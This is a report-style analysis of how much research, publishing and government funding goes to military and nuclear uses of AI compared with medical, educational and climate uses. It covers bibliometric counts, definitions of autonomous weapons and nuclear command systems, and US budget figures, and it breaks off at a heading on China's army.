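# Research attention to military and nuclear uses of AI compared with civilian uses

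## What counts as research attention and as military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones and schedule repairs, and the United States is deciding where to use AI in its nuclear early-warning systems. Civilians use AI in hospitals, schools and climate modeling, among other areas. Researchers study some of these uses more than others, and people who follow the field disagree about whether military uses get too little attention.

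*"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that people in the AI ethics movement worry about deceptive or biased chatbots and misread medical scans but say next to nothing about weapons. It attributes this silence partly to military funding for a good deal of AI research. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with a similar complaint that talk of a future doomsday hides the AI weapons already killing people.

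Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, says in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that scores of academic and think-tank projects have already studied AI and nuclear war, with millions of dollars in grants. He objects that they study a machine that decides to launch, when he thinks the likelier danger is that AI pushes human leaders into a war.

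The Current Affairs claim is about the AI ethics community and all types of weapons, while Singer's is about security scholars and one type of weapon. Whether either claim is right depends a good deal on what is counted.

### Measures of attention

Research attention means the effort devoted to a subject, as measured by papers, funding, policy text or stated research questions. These measures can give different results. A defence ministry may spend heavily on a system and publish nothing about it, while a philosopher with no grant publishes six articles on autonomous weapons. Bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting and classifying publications, would record only the philosopher's work.

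In content analysis, readers code documents such as laws, guidelines and strategies by fixed rules and count how often each subject comes up. It helps to separate breadth, the share of documents that mention a subject, from depth, the share that treat it in detail. A government could mention defence in every AI strategy it issues without ever discussing it at length.

### The forms of military AI

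Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics to the choice of targets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists command, intelligence, autonomous vehicles, cyber operations, supply, training and office work such as recruitment and finance, and points out that many of these involve no weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the term from the debate as far as possible, because a criticism of one type of system often fails against another. The worry that a tired officer will approve a machine's list of targets without checking it has little bearing on software that orders spare parts. A single total for "military AI" papers would combine research on both kinds of system.

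An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a case from 6 July 2026, when a group of Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, beyond their operators' control. AI guided the drones towards fuel canisters near a petrol station, but one miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter.

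Governments have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them. They fear that a definition without the word "identify" might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, think that selecting a target already includes identifying it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) uses a much wider definition that includes systems where AI only advises. A search for research on AI weapons would find far more papers under that definition than under India's.

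Autonomous weapons are also the form of military AI that scholars and diplomats know best. French, in *War and Technology*, observes that military ethicists and international lawyers have already paid them considerable attention. According to SIPRI, the policy debate widened to other military uses only in 2023. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied. When he asked about other military uses of AI, 31 states did, according to Bruun and colleagues, who count 49 submissions in total. They take the difference as a sign that states have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons.

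A decision-support system is software that gives a commander or analyst information or recommendations but does not act itself. Armies have had such systems since the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data and can rank courses of action or propose targets. The difference between advising and acting can be small. Current Affairs describes Lavender, an Israeli system that picks out suspected Hamas members from patterns in their behaviour and passes the names to a person for cursory approval. Lavender counts as decision support because a person orders the attack, but the label becomes less accurate the less time that person spends on each name.

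Intelligence analysis overlaps with decision support. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, from the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, ship signals and social media posts, tracks objects in them, and accepts questions in plain English. Military AI also includes logistics programs that predict when an engine will fail or plan a supply convoy's route. Armies often adapt these programs from civilian software, and few people outside the armed forces write about their ethics.

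### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The American version comprises about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its task as an "always/never" requirement, meaning that a president's launch order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

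In a crisis, the chain would run roughly as follows. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile. The US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor agree, so a fault in one satellite should not trigger one. Computers calculate where and when the missile will land. Officers check the track against other intelligence and judge whether the alarm is false. The president confers with advisers and decides whether to fire. If the president decides to fire, an authenticated message goes to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Singer puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at about 15 to 30 minutes.

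AI could be used at nearly every step before a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect it mainly in warning, where it could merge sensor data and tell warheads from decoys, and in decision support, where it could draft options within moments. They also think it could re-rank targets as new intelligence arrives and keep messages moving through damaged networks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with known ones, or detect a broken sensor. Judging whether a launch is an attack is harder than detecting it, because it takes political context that, as Agahi notes, the software may lack. *Left of Launch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws attention to uses even further from the president's decision, such as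 maintenance, physical security and modelling for missile design.

What counts as military AI also depends on the kind of software included. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) contrasts rules-based programs, which always give the same answer to the same input, with neural networks, which learn patterns in ways that are hard for people to follow. Warning systems have used automation for decades, so an old paper on automated warning may have little to do with current concerns about AI.

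US policy on the launch decision is fairly clear. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop", and Congress has since declared that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's order. Outsiders know less about the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), much of which is secret. Saltini and colleagues infer many of the likely uses of AI from public statements and budget-era documents on modernisation. Many of the satellites and radios used for NC3 also serve conventional forces, so a paper on AI for military communications may bear on nuclear weapons without mentioning them.

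### Building systems and studying their risks

Development research aims to build an AI system or make it perform better. Risk and governance research covers what could go wrong with a system, and the rules, tests and institutions that could prevent it. Some papers do both, but the difference is usually easy to see.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is development research. The team, from defence firms and research institutes in six European countries, tested whether publicly available object detectors would work on military targets. They ran eight families of detector, trained on public image collections, on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles from a French military site and a Norwegian testing facility. They then trained the detectors further on civilian drone footage and retested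 them. Bigger models performed better. The extra training improved results on views from the air but worsened them on views from the ground. The best detectors came close to 30 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, and every model performed poorly on small objects seen from above.

All the main findings concern performance. For the test, the team merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into one class, "vehicle", so a detector could score perfectly without telling a bus from a tank. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors trained on civilian pictures, but it leaves out the distinction a lawyer would ask about first. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find military objects with computer vision, alongside the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires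 armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. A risk study would measure how often a detector and a hurried operator together fail to make these distinctions, and in what conditions.

If a hundred teams published benchmarks like this one and nobody published the risk study, a bibliometric search would return many papers on AI and targeting, but a legislator looking for the error rate on buses would not find it in any of them. One benchmark cannot show that the real field looks like this. Finding out requires counting development papers and risk papers separately.

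### Hard cases at the boundary

This report classifies each publication by the use it studies, because much AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, the drone footage in the experiment by Liezenga and colleagues came from VisDrone, a public collection of images of Chinese cities and suburbs with labels for pedestrians, cars and buses. The paper that introduced VisDrone counts as civilian research even if a defence laboratory later uses the images, while the paper that applies them to military targets counts as military research. Classifying publications by every possible later use would make most of computer vision weapons research and leave little civilian research for comparison.

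The rule understates how much civilian work flows into weapons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes dual use as the transfer of data, methods and even categories from one use to another. For example, a system that maps floods may later be used to watch a border, and a label meant for rescue may become a sign of threat. A study of such transfers counts as risk and governance research, and also as military if the system ends up with an armed force.

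Some scientists want civilian and military research kept apart. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) argues for this separation in Germany, where the government has promised to remove obstacles to combining the two. The paper also remarks that civilian products are not optimised for military tasks. The target-detection results partly support this, since the team concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

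AI for military medicine counts as military AI. Persi Paoli and colleagues place diagnostic tools and telemedicine for deployed troops inside the military domain because armed forces use them. Military medicine should be reported separately, though, because the number of papers on battlefield triage doesn't measure attention to weapons. Each paper should be counted once, even if it appears in both a medical and a military search. A study of AI that reads hospital scans still counts as medical if armed forces later buy the product.

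The same institute's work shows that states divide tasks differently between soldiers and civilians. Some send soldiers to police borders, deliver medical supplies or help after floods, while others leave all this to civilians. The same relief-planning program can therefore be military AI in one country and civilian AI in another. No definition fully removes this problem, so comparisons between countries will be less reliable.

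AI for nuclear power stations counts as civilian. So does AI for safeguards, because the users are inspectors and the sites are mostly civilian. Safeguards are the inspections and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Research on verifying limits to nuclear arsenals belongs with risk and governance research on nuclear forces, because its purpose is to restrain those forces. The distinction matters in practice because a search for "AI" and "nuclear" returns papers on reactor maintenance along with papers on launch decisions.

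### Imbalance against what?

Calling research attention unbalanced means comparing it with an amount that would be balanced. That amount can be defined in at least three ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

In a hypothetical example, medical and military AI together account for 10,000 papers, of which 1,000, or 10%, are military. This share is divided by the share that a given baseline would assign to military AI. A result below 1 means that military AI gets too little attention by that baseline.

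| Baseline | Military share under the baseline (invented) | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal volume | 50% | 10% ÷ 50% = 0.2 | Too little |
| In proportion to use | 5% | 10% ÷ 5% = 2 | Too much |
| In proportion to risk | 40% | 10% ÷ 40% = 0.25 | Too little |

An equal number of papers for every field is the easiest baseline to apply, but it is hard to defend. Few people think every field deserves the same amount of research, and the result changes if medicine is split into cardiology and radiology. A baseline proportional to use is easier to defend, but it requires a measure of use, and armies do not publish inventories of their software. Singer says that support roles make up over 90 per cent of military jobs. If AI use follows jobs, which is a guess, most military AI research under this baseline would be on logistics and medicine, and almost none on nuclear launch, where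 Singer thinks no government will hand the decision to AI.

Research volume in proportion to risk comes closest to what people usually mean when they call a problem neglected, which is that it receives little effort relative to its importance. The importance of a danger is roughly the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so a rare event can outweigh more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths counts as much as ten thousand certain deaths. The measure of effort should include only research on risk and governance, since a better target detector may leave the danger unchanged or increase it.

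The probability that AI will cause a nuclear war is harder to estimate than the rate of hospital misdiagnoses, which can be counted, because there is no record of nuclear wars to work from. Current Affairs and Singer both seem to reason from risk but reach very different conclusions, partly because Singer thinks a machine is so unlikely to launch the missiles that there are already too many studies of it.

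## Counts of published papers

The 10,000 papers in that example are hypothetical, but researchers have published real counts for both medicine and defence. The count for medical AI is about 2,000 times the count for military AI. That ratio is almost useless because of how researchers produced the two counts. A fair count would probably still find many more papers on medicine, but nobody seems to have done one.

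### How a count is made

Bibliometric counts use databases of published papers. Web of Science and Scopus are commercial indexes that cover most academic fields, while PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, covers biomedicine. None of them includes every paper, so the choice of database partly determines the result.

The researcher next writes a search string, a list of terms joined by AND and OR. The database usually checks the string against titles, abstracts and keywords, not the full text. The researcher then filters the results by year, language, document type or subject category, and may read titles to remove papers that matched by accident. Finally, a person or a program sorts the remaining papers into classes, such as "radiology" or "ethics".

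Each filter applied to a search can greatly change the number of papers counted. For *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, Fayda-Kinik searched Web of Science in November 2024 for papers on AI in universities and found 37,545. Limiting the years to 2014–2024 left 31,995, and keeping only journal articles left 21,192. Of these, Web of Science filed 2,524 under education. Removing articles in other languages, with missing abstracts or keywords, or on other subjects left a final total of 2,195.

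The education step removed nearly nine in ten articles. Many of them may have had nothing to do with teaching, because the search terms included "university" and "college". But the step would also have removed an engineering journal article in which a computer scientist described a tutoring program they had built.

Other counts of papers on AI in education vary just as widely. *Understanding the Growth of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Research through Bibliometric Analysis* (2024) used 29 keywords and found 4,673 articles in Web of Science up to September 2023. It cites an earlier search of the same database that used 17 keywords and found 2,686, and a Scopus search that used four keywords and found 457. *Artificial intelligence in education*, by Lim, Ahmad and colleagues, used 291 publications from Web of Science. The largest of these totals is 16 times the smallest, a difference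 too large to be explained by a change in the amount of research between searches.

### The medical counts

The yearly review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* counts medical papers on AI. On 1 January 2024, Awasthi, Mishra and colleagues searched PubMed for English-language papers on human subjects from the previous year that matched "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", and found 23,306. The same search a year later, for the 2024 edition, returned 28,180. The total for 2019 was 3,351.

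Most of these papers describe work that is not yet close to use in patient care. The reviewers used a language model, trained on hand-labelled papers, to identify "mature" research, meaning papers on AI systems whose output could directly inform a patient's care. The model classified 1,612 papers from 2023 (7 per cent) and 1,693 from 2024 (6 per cent) as mature.

The reviewers checked the mature papers from 2023 by hand and excluded 346, about a fifth of those the model had selected, because they were not about AI. Most of the 346 concerned robotic surgery or were not studies of humans. The other 21,694 papers were too many to check by hand, so the headline total could include thousands that don't belong.

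The reviewers' count of mature papers fell from 250 in 2020 to 36 in 2021, then rose to 600 in 2022. Clinical research rarely changes that fast, so the search or the classifier probably caused some of the swing.

Nobody seems to have published a total for 2025 by the same method. Narrower counts suggest the total rose again. *Global Trends of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Family Medicine* gives 531 papers for 2024 and 792 for 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence in Public Health* gives 576 and 659. Adding these counts would not produce a medical total, because the searches differ and some papers would appear in more than one.

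### The defence counts

*Scientometric Study of Research on AI & ML Application in Defence Technology* (Pandey, Chakraborty and Khandal, 2024), published in a journal of India's Defence Research and Development Organisation, counted 417 papers from 1991 to January 2023. This is the count that makes military AI look smallest. Pandey, Chakraborty and Khandal searched Web of Science for papers in English that contained at least one of 17 AI terms, from "expert systems" to "deep learning", and at least one of 12 defence terms, such as "battlefield", "warfare" or "autonomous weapon". They then read the titles and removed irrelevant papers.

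Their list includes "military" only in phrases such as "military technology" and "military innovation". A paper on military logistics would therefore count only if its title, abstract or keywords included one of the listed terms. The European comparison of target detectors described earlier has none of them in its title.

For *Military Applications of Machine Learning*, Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022) searched Web of Science for "machine learning" together with "military", up to the end of 2021, and kept 525 documents. This search would miss a paper on autonomous weapons that used only the term "artificial intelligence". It did pick up many papers on military medicine. Web of Science files 19 of the 525 documents under psychiatry and 11 under surgery, and one of the main themes is post-traumatic stress, including attempts to predict it in Danish soldiers who served in Iraq.

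The two totals are similar but probably cover rather different sets of papers. Neither separates development research from research on risk and governance. The main sources in the Indian study include the engineering journal IEEE Access and the Defence Science Journal, but also the Leiden Journal of International Law and the California Law Review. The 417 papers can therefore include both engineering work on improving a guidance system and legal work on whether its use is permitted.

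### The ratio worked through

The Indian study covers 417 papers over 33 calendar years, if January 2023 counts as a year, which is an average of 12.6 papers a year. The medical total for 2024 is 28,180, so a naive comparison gives a ratio of about 2,200 to one.

This compares a single recent year in medicine with a defence average that goes back to 1991. Pandey and colleagues report a sharp increase in defence papers after 2017, and Galán and colleagues found a similar increase from 2016, so the average of 12.6 is surely too low for a recent year.

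*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* starts from 296,499 articles on AI models published over a similar period, 1998 to 2024, in MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed. That is an average of about 11,000 medical articles a year, which lowers the ratio to roughly 870.

The amount of filtering also differs. The Indian team read every title, while the medical total of 28,180 is an unchecked search result. In the MEDLINE study, a classifier picked out 6,188 of the 296,499 articles as work on AI models that support clinical decisions, and further screening left 510 that tested a model in a real clinical setting. That is about 19 a year, compared with 12.6 for defence.

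| Medical papers per year | Defence papers per year | Medical papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| 28,180 (all papers, 2024) | 12.6 | about 2,200 |
| 11,000 (all papers, average 1998–2024) | 12.6 | about 870 |
| 1,693 (mature papers, 2024) | 12.6 | about 134 |
| 19 (tested in real clinics, average 1998–2024) | 12.6 | about 1.5 |

None of these ratios is right. The last, 1.5, is as unfair to medicine as the first, 2,200, is to defence, because the Indian team did not require systems to have been tried in the field, which would have reduced its count of 417 too. Both ratios are calculated correctly, so people can cite 2,200 to argue that military AI is neglected or 1.5 to argue that it is not.

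The difference between the databases is harder to correct for. Everything in PubMed is biomedical, so the medical search needed no medical terms. Web of Science covers nearly every subject, so a defence search needs defence terms and misses papers that use different wording. The number of papers the 12 terms missed is unknown.

*Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, a medical count with a design closer to the Indian one, required both an AI term and a radiotherapy term in the title or abstract. It found 451 papers for 2025 alone, more than the Indian team found for defence in over three decades. The medical count still relies on PubMed, and the defence terms are still narrow. But radiotherapy is a small part of medicine, so better search terms seem unlikely to close the gap between defence and medicine as a whole. Medicine probably does lead in the open literature,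 though the size of its lead is unknown.

### Autonomous weapons, nuclear forces and climate

Research on autonomous weapons gives another reason to think that 417 is too low. *Reconstructing International Humanitarian Law for the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Yulian, Kustiawan and colleagues, 2026) reports 621 documents in Scopus from 2014 to 2025 on such weapons and international law. Legal research on one kind of weapon is only part of the research on AI in defence, so its count should be the smaller of the two. The different database and later end date may explain some of the excess.

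The team describes removing duplicates and off-topic papers in several rounds but reports 621 documents both before and after, so it is safest to treat that number as a raw search result.

*The Use of AI and Robotics in Armed Conflicts*, by Meslin, Ten Thij and colleagues, reports a much smaller total from a larger set of databases. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and the legal database HeinOnline for work published between 2012 and February 2024 and found 162 articles, of which they could obtain 114. Of the 44 they obtained that were published after 2022, only eight mention the war in Ukraine and seven the war in Gaza, so at least 29 mention neither.

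Most of these legal and ethical articles are risk and governance research. They support the impression that autonomous weapons are the form of military AI that scholars know best, but they cannot show whether these weapons receive enough attention.

Nobody seems to have published a count of papers on AI in nuclear forces. The closest thing is Singer's informed impression that scores of academic and think-tank projects have studied the subject. A count would be hard to do well. Besides the problem of papers on reactors, a paper on early warning or deterrence may use neither the American term "NC3" nor the word "launch". Much of the work also appears in think-tank reports, like the ones from Chatham House and CSIS cited earlier, which the big academic databases mostly leave out. A count of journal articles could therefore make the field look almost empty even if policy institutes were publishing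 a report every month.

The count for climate research is also low. Abdullah and Baharom found 399 publications on AI in climate change research in Web of Science and Scopus between 1996 and 2024, or about 14 a year, almost the same as the Indian average for defence. If both counts were accurate, the main contrast would be between medicine and all other fields, rather than between civilian and military research. But the climate total looks too low, because a scientist who uses AI to predict rainfall or sea ice may never write "climate change" in an abstract, just as an engineer who uses it to detect tanks may never write "warfare".

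### What a like-for-like count would need

A fair count would use the same database, AI search terms, years, languages and document types for every field. The search terms that define each field would also have to be equally broad, which is the hard part because there is no obvious way to tell whether "battlefield" is as broad as "radiotherapy".

To correct a count, researchers usually have people read a random sample of papers and check what the search got wrong. Suppose a search finds 20,000 medical papers and 1,000 military ones, a ratio of 20 to one. If the search caught 90 per cent of the medical papers in the sample but only half of the military ones, the corrected totals are about 22,200 and 2,000, and the ratio drops to about 11 to one.

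In *A call for action for coupling Artificial Intelligence Research and Sustainable Development*, Chavarro, Pérez-Taborda and Avila tested two ways of identifying engineering papers on AI that address the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that include health, education and action on climate change. They compared the results of an expert-written keyword list and a machine-learning program with human judgements on 1,000 random documents. The keyword list did better, so they used it. Neither of the defence studies reports a comparable test.

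The count closest to like-for-like also uses the development goals. *Artificial intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (Singh, Kanaujia and colleagues, 2024) examined which goals 20 years of AI publications served. Health and clean energy had the most applications of AI, and education, climate action, cities, and peace and justice also featured. This ranking is much more trustworthy than a comparison of separate studies because all the papers went through one procedure.

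No UN development goal covers armed forces. The closest is the goal on peace, justice and strong institutions, but a paper on missile guidance would not normally belong there. The best available comparison therefore covers medicine, education and climate but leaves out military uses. Adding a military class to the same set of papers would be a modest project and would be more informative than another separate count of defence research.

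### Secret and unpublished work

Counts of published papers miss some research because, as Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) point out in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, the research literature excludes classified work and whatever companies keep to themselves. Galán and colleagues had no access to military databases. They suggest that governments probably place fewer strategic limits on medical research, which would help explain why soldiers' mental health is so prominent in their results.

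Only about 15 per cent of the defence papers that Pandey and colleagues studied had authors from more than one country. They suggest that rules against sharing weapons data may be a large part of the reason. They included only papers in English, so they missed some work by Chinese and Russian engineers, who often publish in their own languages.

Outsiders cannot tell how much military AI research goes unpublished, but it is unlikely to resemble the published work. A contractor with a new method of target recognition has commercial and security reasons to keep it secret, while a law professor who thinks the method unlawful has good reason to publish. Secrecy therefore probably hides more development research than risk and governance research. If so, counts of published papers understate the amount of military AI research and overstate the share that deals with its dangers.

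Some risk research is also secret, because armed forces test their own systems for failures. This work may well make weapons safer, but it does little to help legislators or foreign governments find out how often a system fails.

### Civilian papers with other uses

Other relevant papers are public but look civilian. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, is the best-studied case. In a 2025 Nature paper, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied how research in this field leads to surveillance technology. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, they analysed more than 19,000 papers given at a major computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

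This method can detect uses that are not mentioned in a paper. If a paper describes a way to track "objects" and a later patent uses it to follow shoppers, the citation connects the two. The team found that papers often referred to people as objects. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The conference also grew enormously in that time, so the increase in their share must have been smaller.

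Acharya and colleagues estimated that about 14,000 of some 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5 per cent, dealt with the visual surveillance of people. Birhane later rejected the general view that only a small part of computer vision research is harmful, according to Trinity College Dublin, where she works.

The two results are compatible, because the teams counted different things. Acharya's team looked for six named tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person on different cameras. They left out vehicle tracking, the general term "video surveillance", and techniques such as cleaning up grainy images, which are as useful for wedding photographs as for security footage. They call their estimate conservative. The Nature team's 90 per cent includes any paper that extracts data about humans, presumably even one about software that helps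 physiotherapists study how patients walk. The share of computer vision research that is about surveillance in the ordinary sense probably lies in the wide gap between the two figures.

Surveillance also has many users outside the military, including police forces, shops and phone companies. In a commentary published with the Nature study, Jathan Sadowski lists the military, the police and corporations together as users of this research, and the published figures do not separate them. Even so, surveillance papers with military uses they don't state could easily outnumber the papers counted as defence research. If armed forces used just 3 per cent of the 14,000 surveillance papers, that would be about 420 papers, roughly as many as the 417 in the Indian study.

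Counts that classify each paper by the use it studies put nearly all of this research in the civilian category. A low military count is poor evidence that little research serves military ends, because armies can read civilian journals and they pay for some of the university research published there.

Much AI research has no stated use to classify. Acharya's team examined 68,400 computer vision papers from 2019 and found general tasks, such as object detection, in roughly half of them, while tasks tied to one application were fairly rare. Chavarro and colleagues found something similar in engineering when they searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 220,127 AI documents in IEEE Xplore, the database of an international engineers' association, for the topics of the development goals. Only 8 to 30 per cent of the documents addressed any of these topics, depending on the field of engineering.

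That leaves 70 to 92 per cent with no stated connection to health, education, climate or any other goal. Some of those papers name an application, such as video games, share trading or missiles, so the proportion with no application must be lower. Many of the rest are probably about making a neural network faster or more accurate at whatever task it is later used for.

Comparing "medical" with "military" papers leaves out this general research, which both hospitals and armies build on. The papers that introduced the publicly available detectors in the European target-detection test would probably not appear in any of the medical or defence counts.

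## Budgets, contracts and grants

Military AI appears much smaller than medical AI in paper counts but much larger in the US budget. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $102.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI, about 137 times what the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, planned to spend on AI research in 2026. Most of the $102.5 billion would buy drones, computers and supply depots, so this ratio is about as misleading as the one between medical and military papers.

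The budget request covers building, buying and running military systems, and only part of it is for AI. Funding to study the risks of military AI is much harder to trace, and most grants with published amounts are for a few hundred thousand dollars each. The gap is partly due to hardware costing much more than employing scholars. A budget is much better evidence of what a government wants to own than of how carefully anyone has thought about it.

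### The Pentagon's request for 2027

The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the US defence department, now also called the Department of War, itemises $102.5 billion in proposed spending. A drone programme called Drone Dominance would get $53.6 billion and AI computing centres $46 billion. Another $2.4 billion would go to "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret. The remaining $500 million would fund the use of AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance.

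Much of the drone money has little to do with AI. About $16.9 billion would buy unmanned aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles, and $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites against enemy drones. Leased depots, thousands of containers and other logistics would get $13.5 billion, and staff, exercises and upkeep $4.3 billion. The software and testing that let drones work together, probably the part closest to AI research, would get $4.5 billion, or about 8 per cent of the total.

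The computing centres are harder to classify because the same processors could plan supply convoys or rank targets, and the request does not divide the $46 billion by use. The department says it has bought its AI processors piecemeal, in clusters that do not connect. It wants government-owned centres instead, some next to regional military headquarters and some small enough to fit in a container.

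Other totals in the press cover different combinations of the same items. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the $53.6 billion as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", which is more accurate than "AI". MeriTalk gives $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. That total covers systems such as Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, but also the $46 billion for computing, so adding it to the $102.5 billion would count the computing centres twice.

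It is also unclear how much of this money the Pentagon will get. All $102.5 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget laws separately from the yearly spending bills. According to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026), none of those spending bills replaced the missing money. Its list of the largest losses starts with $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is probably mostly the same money as the drone request. The Congressional Research Service notes that nearly all of the drone request relied on reconciliation and that some members of Congress were unhappy about the department's use of it.

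Account names can be a misleading measure of research spending. The Pentagon put $100.5 billion of its reconciliation request under "research, development, test and evaluation" for the department as a whole, but about $40.6 billion of that is for an industrial programme that supports suppliers of rocket motors, missiles and critical minerals such as rare earths.

Nuclear forces hardly appear in this part of the budget. One line gives $8 million to NC3, the nuclear command network, as part of a plan to modernise purchasing, but it doesn't mention AI. Most NC3 money is elsewhere in the defence budget, and an analyst would have to know which radar or satellite programmes used AI to find the share spent on it.

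### Research spending by agency

A fairer comparison counts only research spending, not purchases. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) reports AI research and development by US agency in a common format. It covers actual spending for 2024, estimates for 2025 and the request for 2026, which came to just over $2.8 billion.

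The council splits AI research into programmes that are mainly about AI and the portion of other computing programmes, such as data storage or robotics, that contributes to AI. The table adds the two together for the agencies most relevant here, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | AI programmes, 2026 request | AI portion of other programmes, 2026 request | Total, 2026 request | Total, 2024 actual |
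|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War, including its research agency DARPA | 582.1 | 54.0 | 636.1 | 805.6 |
| National Institutes of Health | 171.9 | 576.3 | 748.2 | 1,270.1 |
| National Science Foundation | 412.0 | 104.7 | 516.7 | 824.9 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 313.3 | 135.3 | 448.6 | 407.5 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (nuclear weapons) | 82.3 | none | 82.3 | 60.0 |
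| Department of Education's research institute | none | 11.3 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (weather, oceans and climate) | 5.6 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 14.5 |

The military request is 3.4 times as large as the NIH's if only programmes mainly about AI are counted. If programmes partly about AI are included, the NIH's request is about 18 per cent larger. Which request is larger therefore depends on how each agency decides what part of a data or robotics programme is AI, and the agencies seem to do this very differently.

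The NIH appears to use a formula to estimate its AI spending. It counted 40.3 per cent of its work on large-scale data as AI in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request, although the budget for that work fell from $1,328 million to $802 million. The share for high-capability computing also stayed at 24.3 per cent. A count of actual research projects would be unlikely to give the same percentages three years in a row, so more than half of the NIH's AI total probably comes from the formula.

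The Department of War, by contrast, seems to undercount its AI research. It requested $197 million for research on robots and autonomous systems but counted only $2.4 million of this as relevant to AI. Counting all of it would raise the military total to about $831 million, more than the NIH's. DARPA reported no AI in its other programmes, which include $1 billion for electronics and $196 million for cyber security.

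The military total also looks low compared with defence research as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* puts the Pentagon's share of the $181.4 billion research request for 2026 at 62 per cent, and the NIH's at 15 per cent. Those shares are roughly $112 billion and $27 billion, so reported AI research would be about 0.6 per cent of defence research and 2.7 per cent of the NIH's. A department that wants $46 billion of AI computers probably does more AI research than is reported. Some of it may be in the budgets of particular aircraft and missiles, and some may be secret.

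The US government appears to spend similar amounts on medical and military AI research, with an unknown extra amount on the military side. In the paper counts, however, medicine is far ahead. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, as may the higher cost of defence research, where a single project can require a test range and a fleet of drones. AI research in education and climate looks tiny in the table, although the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy may pay for work that helps both.

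Between 2024 and the 2026 request, the totals fell by 41 per cent for the NIH and 21 per cent for the military. The council warns that actual spending tends to be higher than requests in important areas. For 2027, R&D World reports proposed cuts of $5 billion at the NIH and 55 per cent at the NSF. AI is partly protected, as the NSF asked for $655 million for it out of a total of $4.86 billion, which includes $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. The AI sum covers education and equipment as well as research, so it does not show that AI research funding has grown since the $517 million in the table.

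None of these figures separates work to build AI from work on its risks. In medicine, the closest figure to a risk budget is $36.4 million for AI research at the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medical devices are safe enough to sell, though some of that money may go to other work. The United States has no equivalent outside regulator for weapons. The armed forces test their own systems, and the cost of that testing is spread across budgets that outsiders cannot easily break down.

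### What China's army asked for

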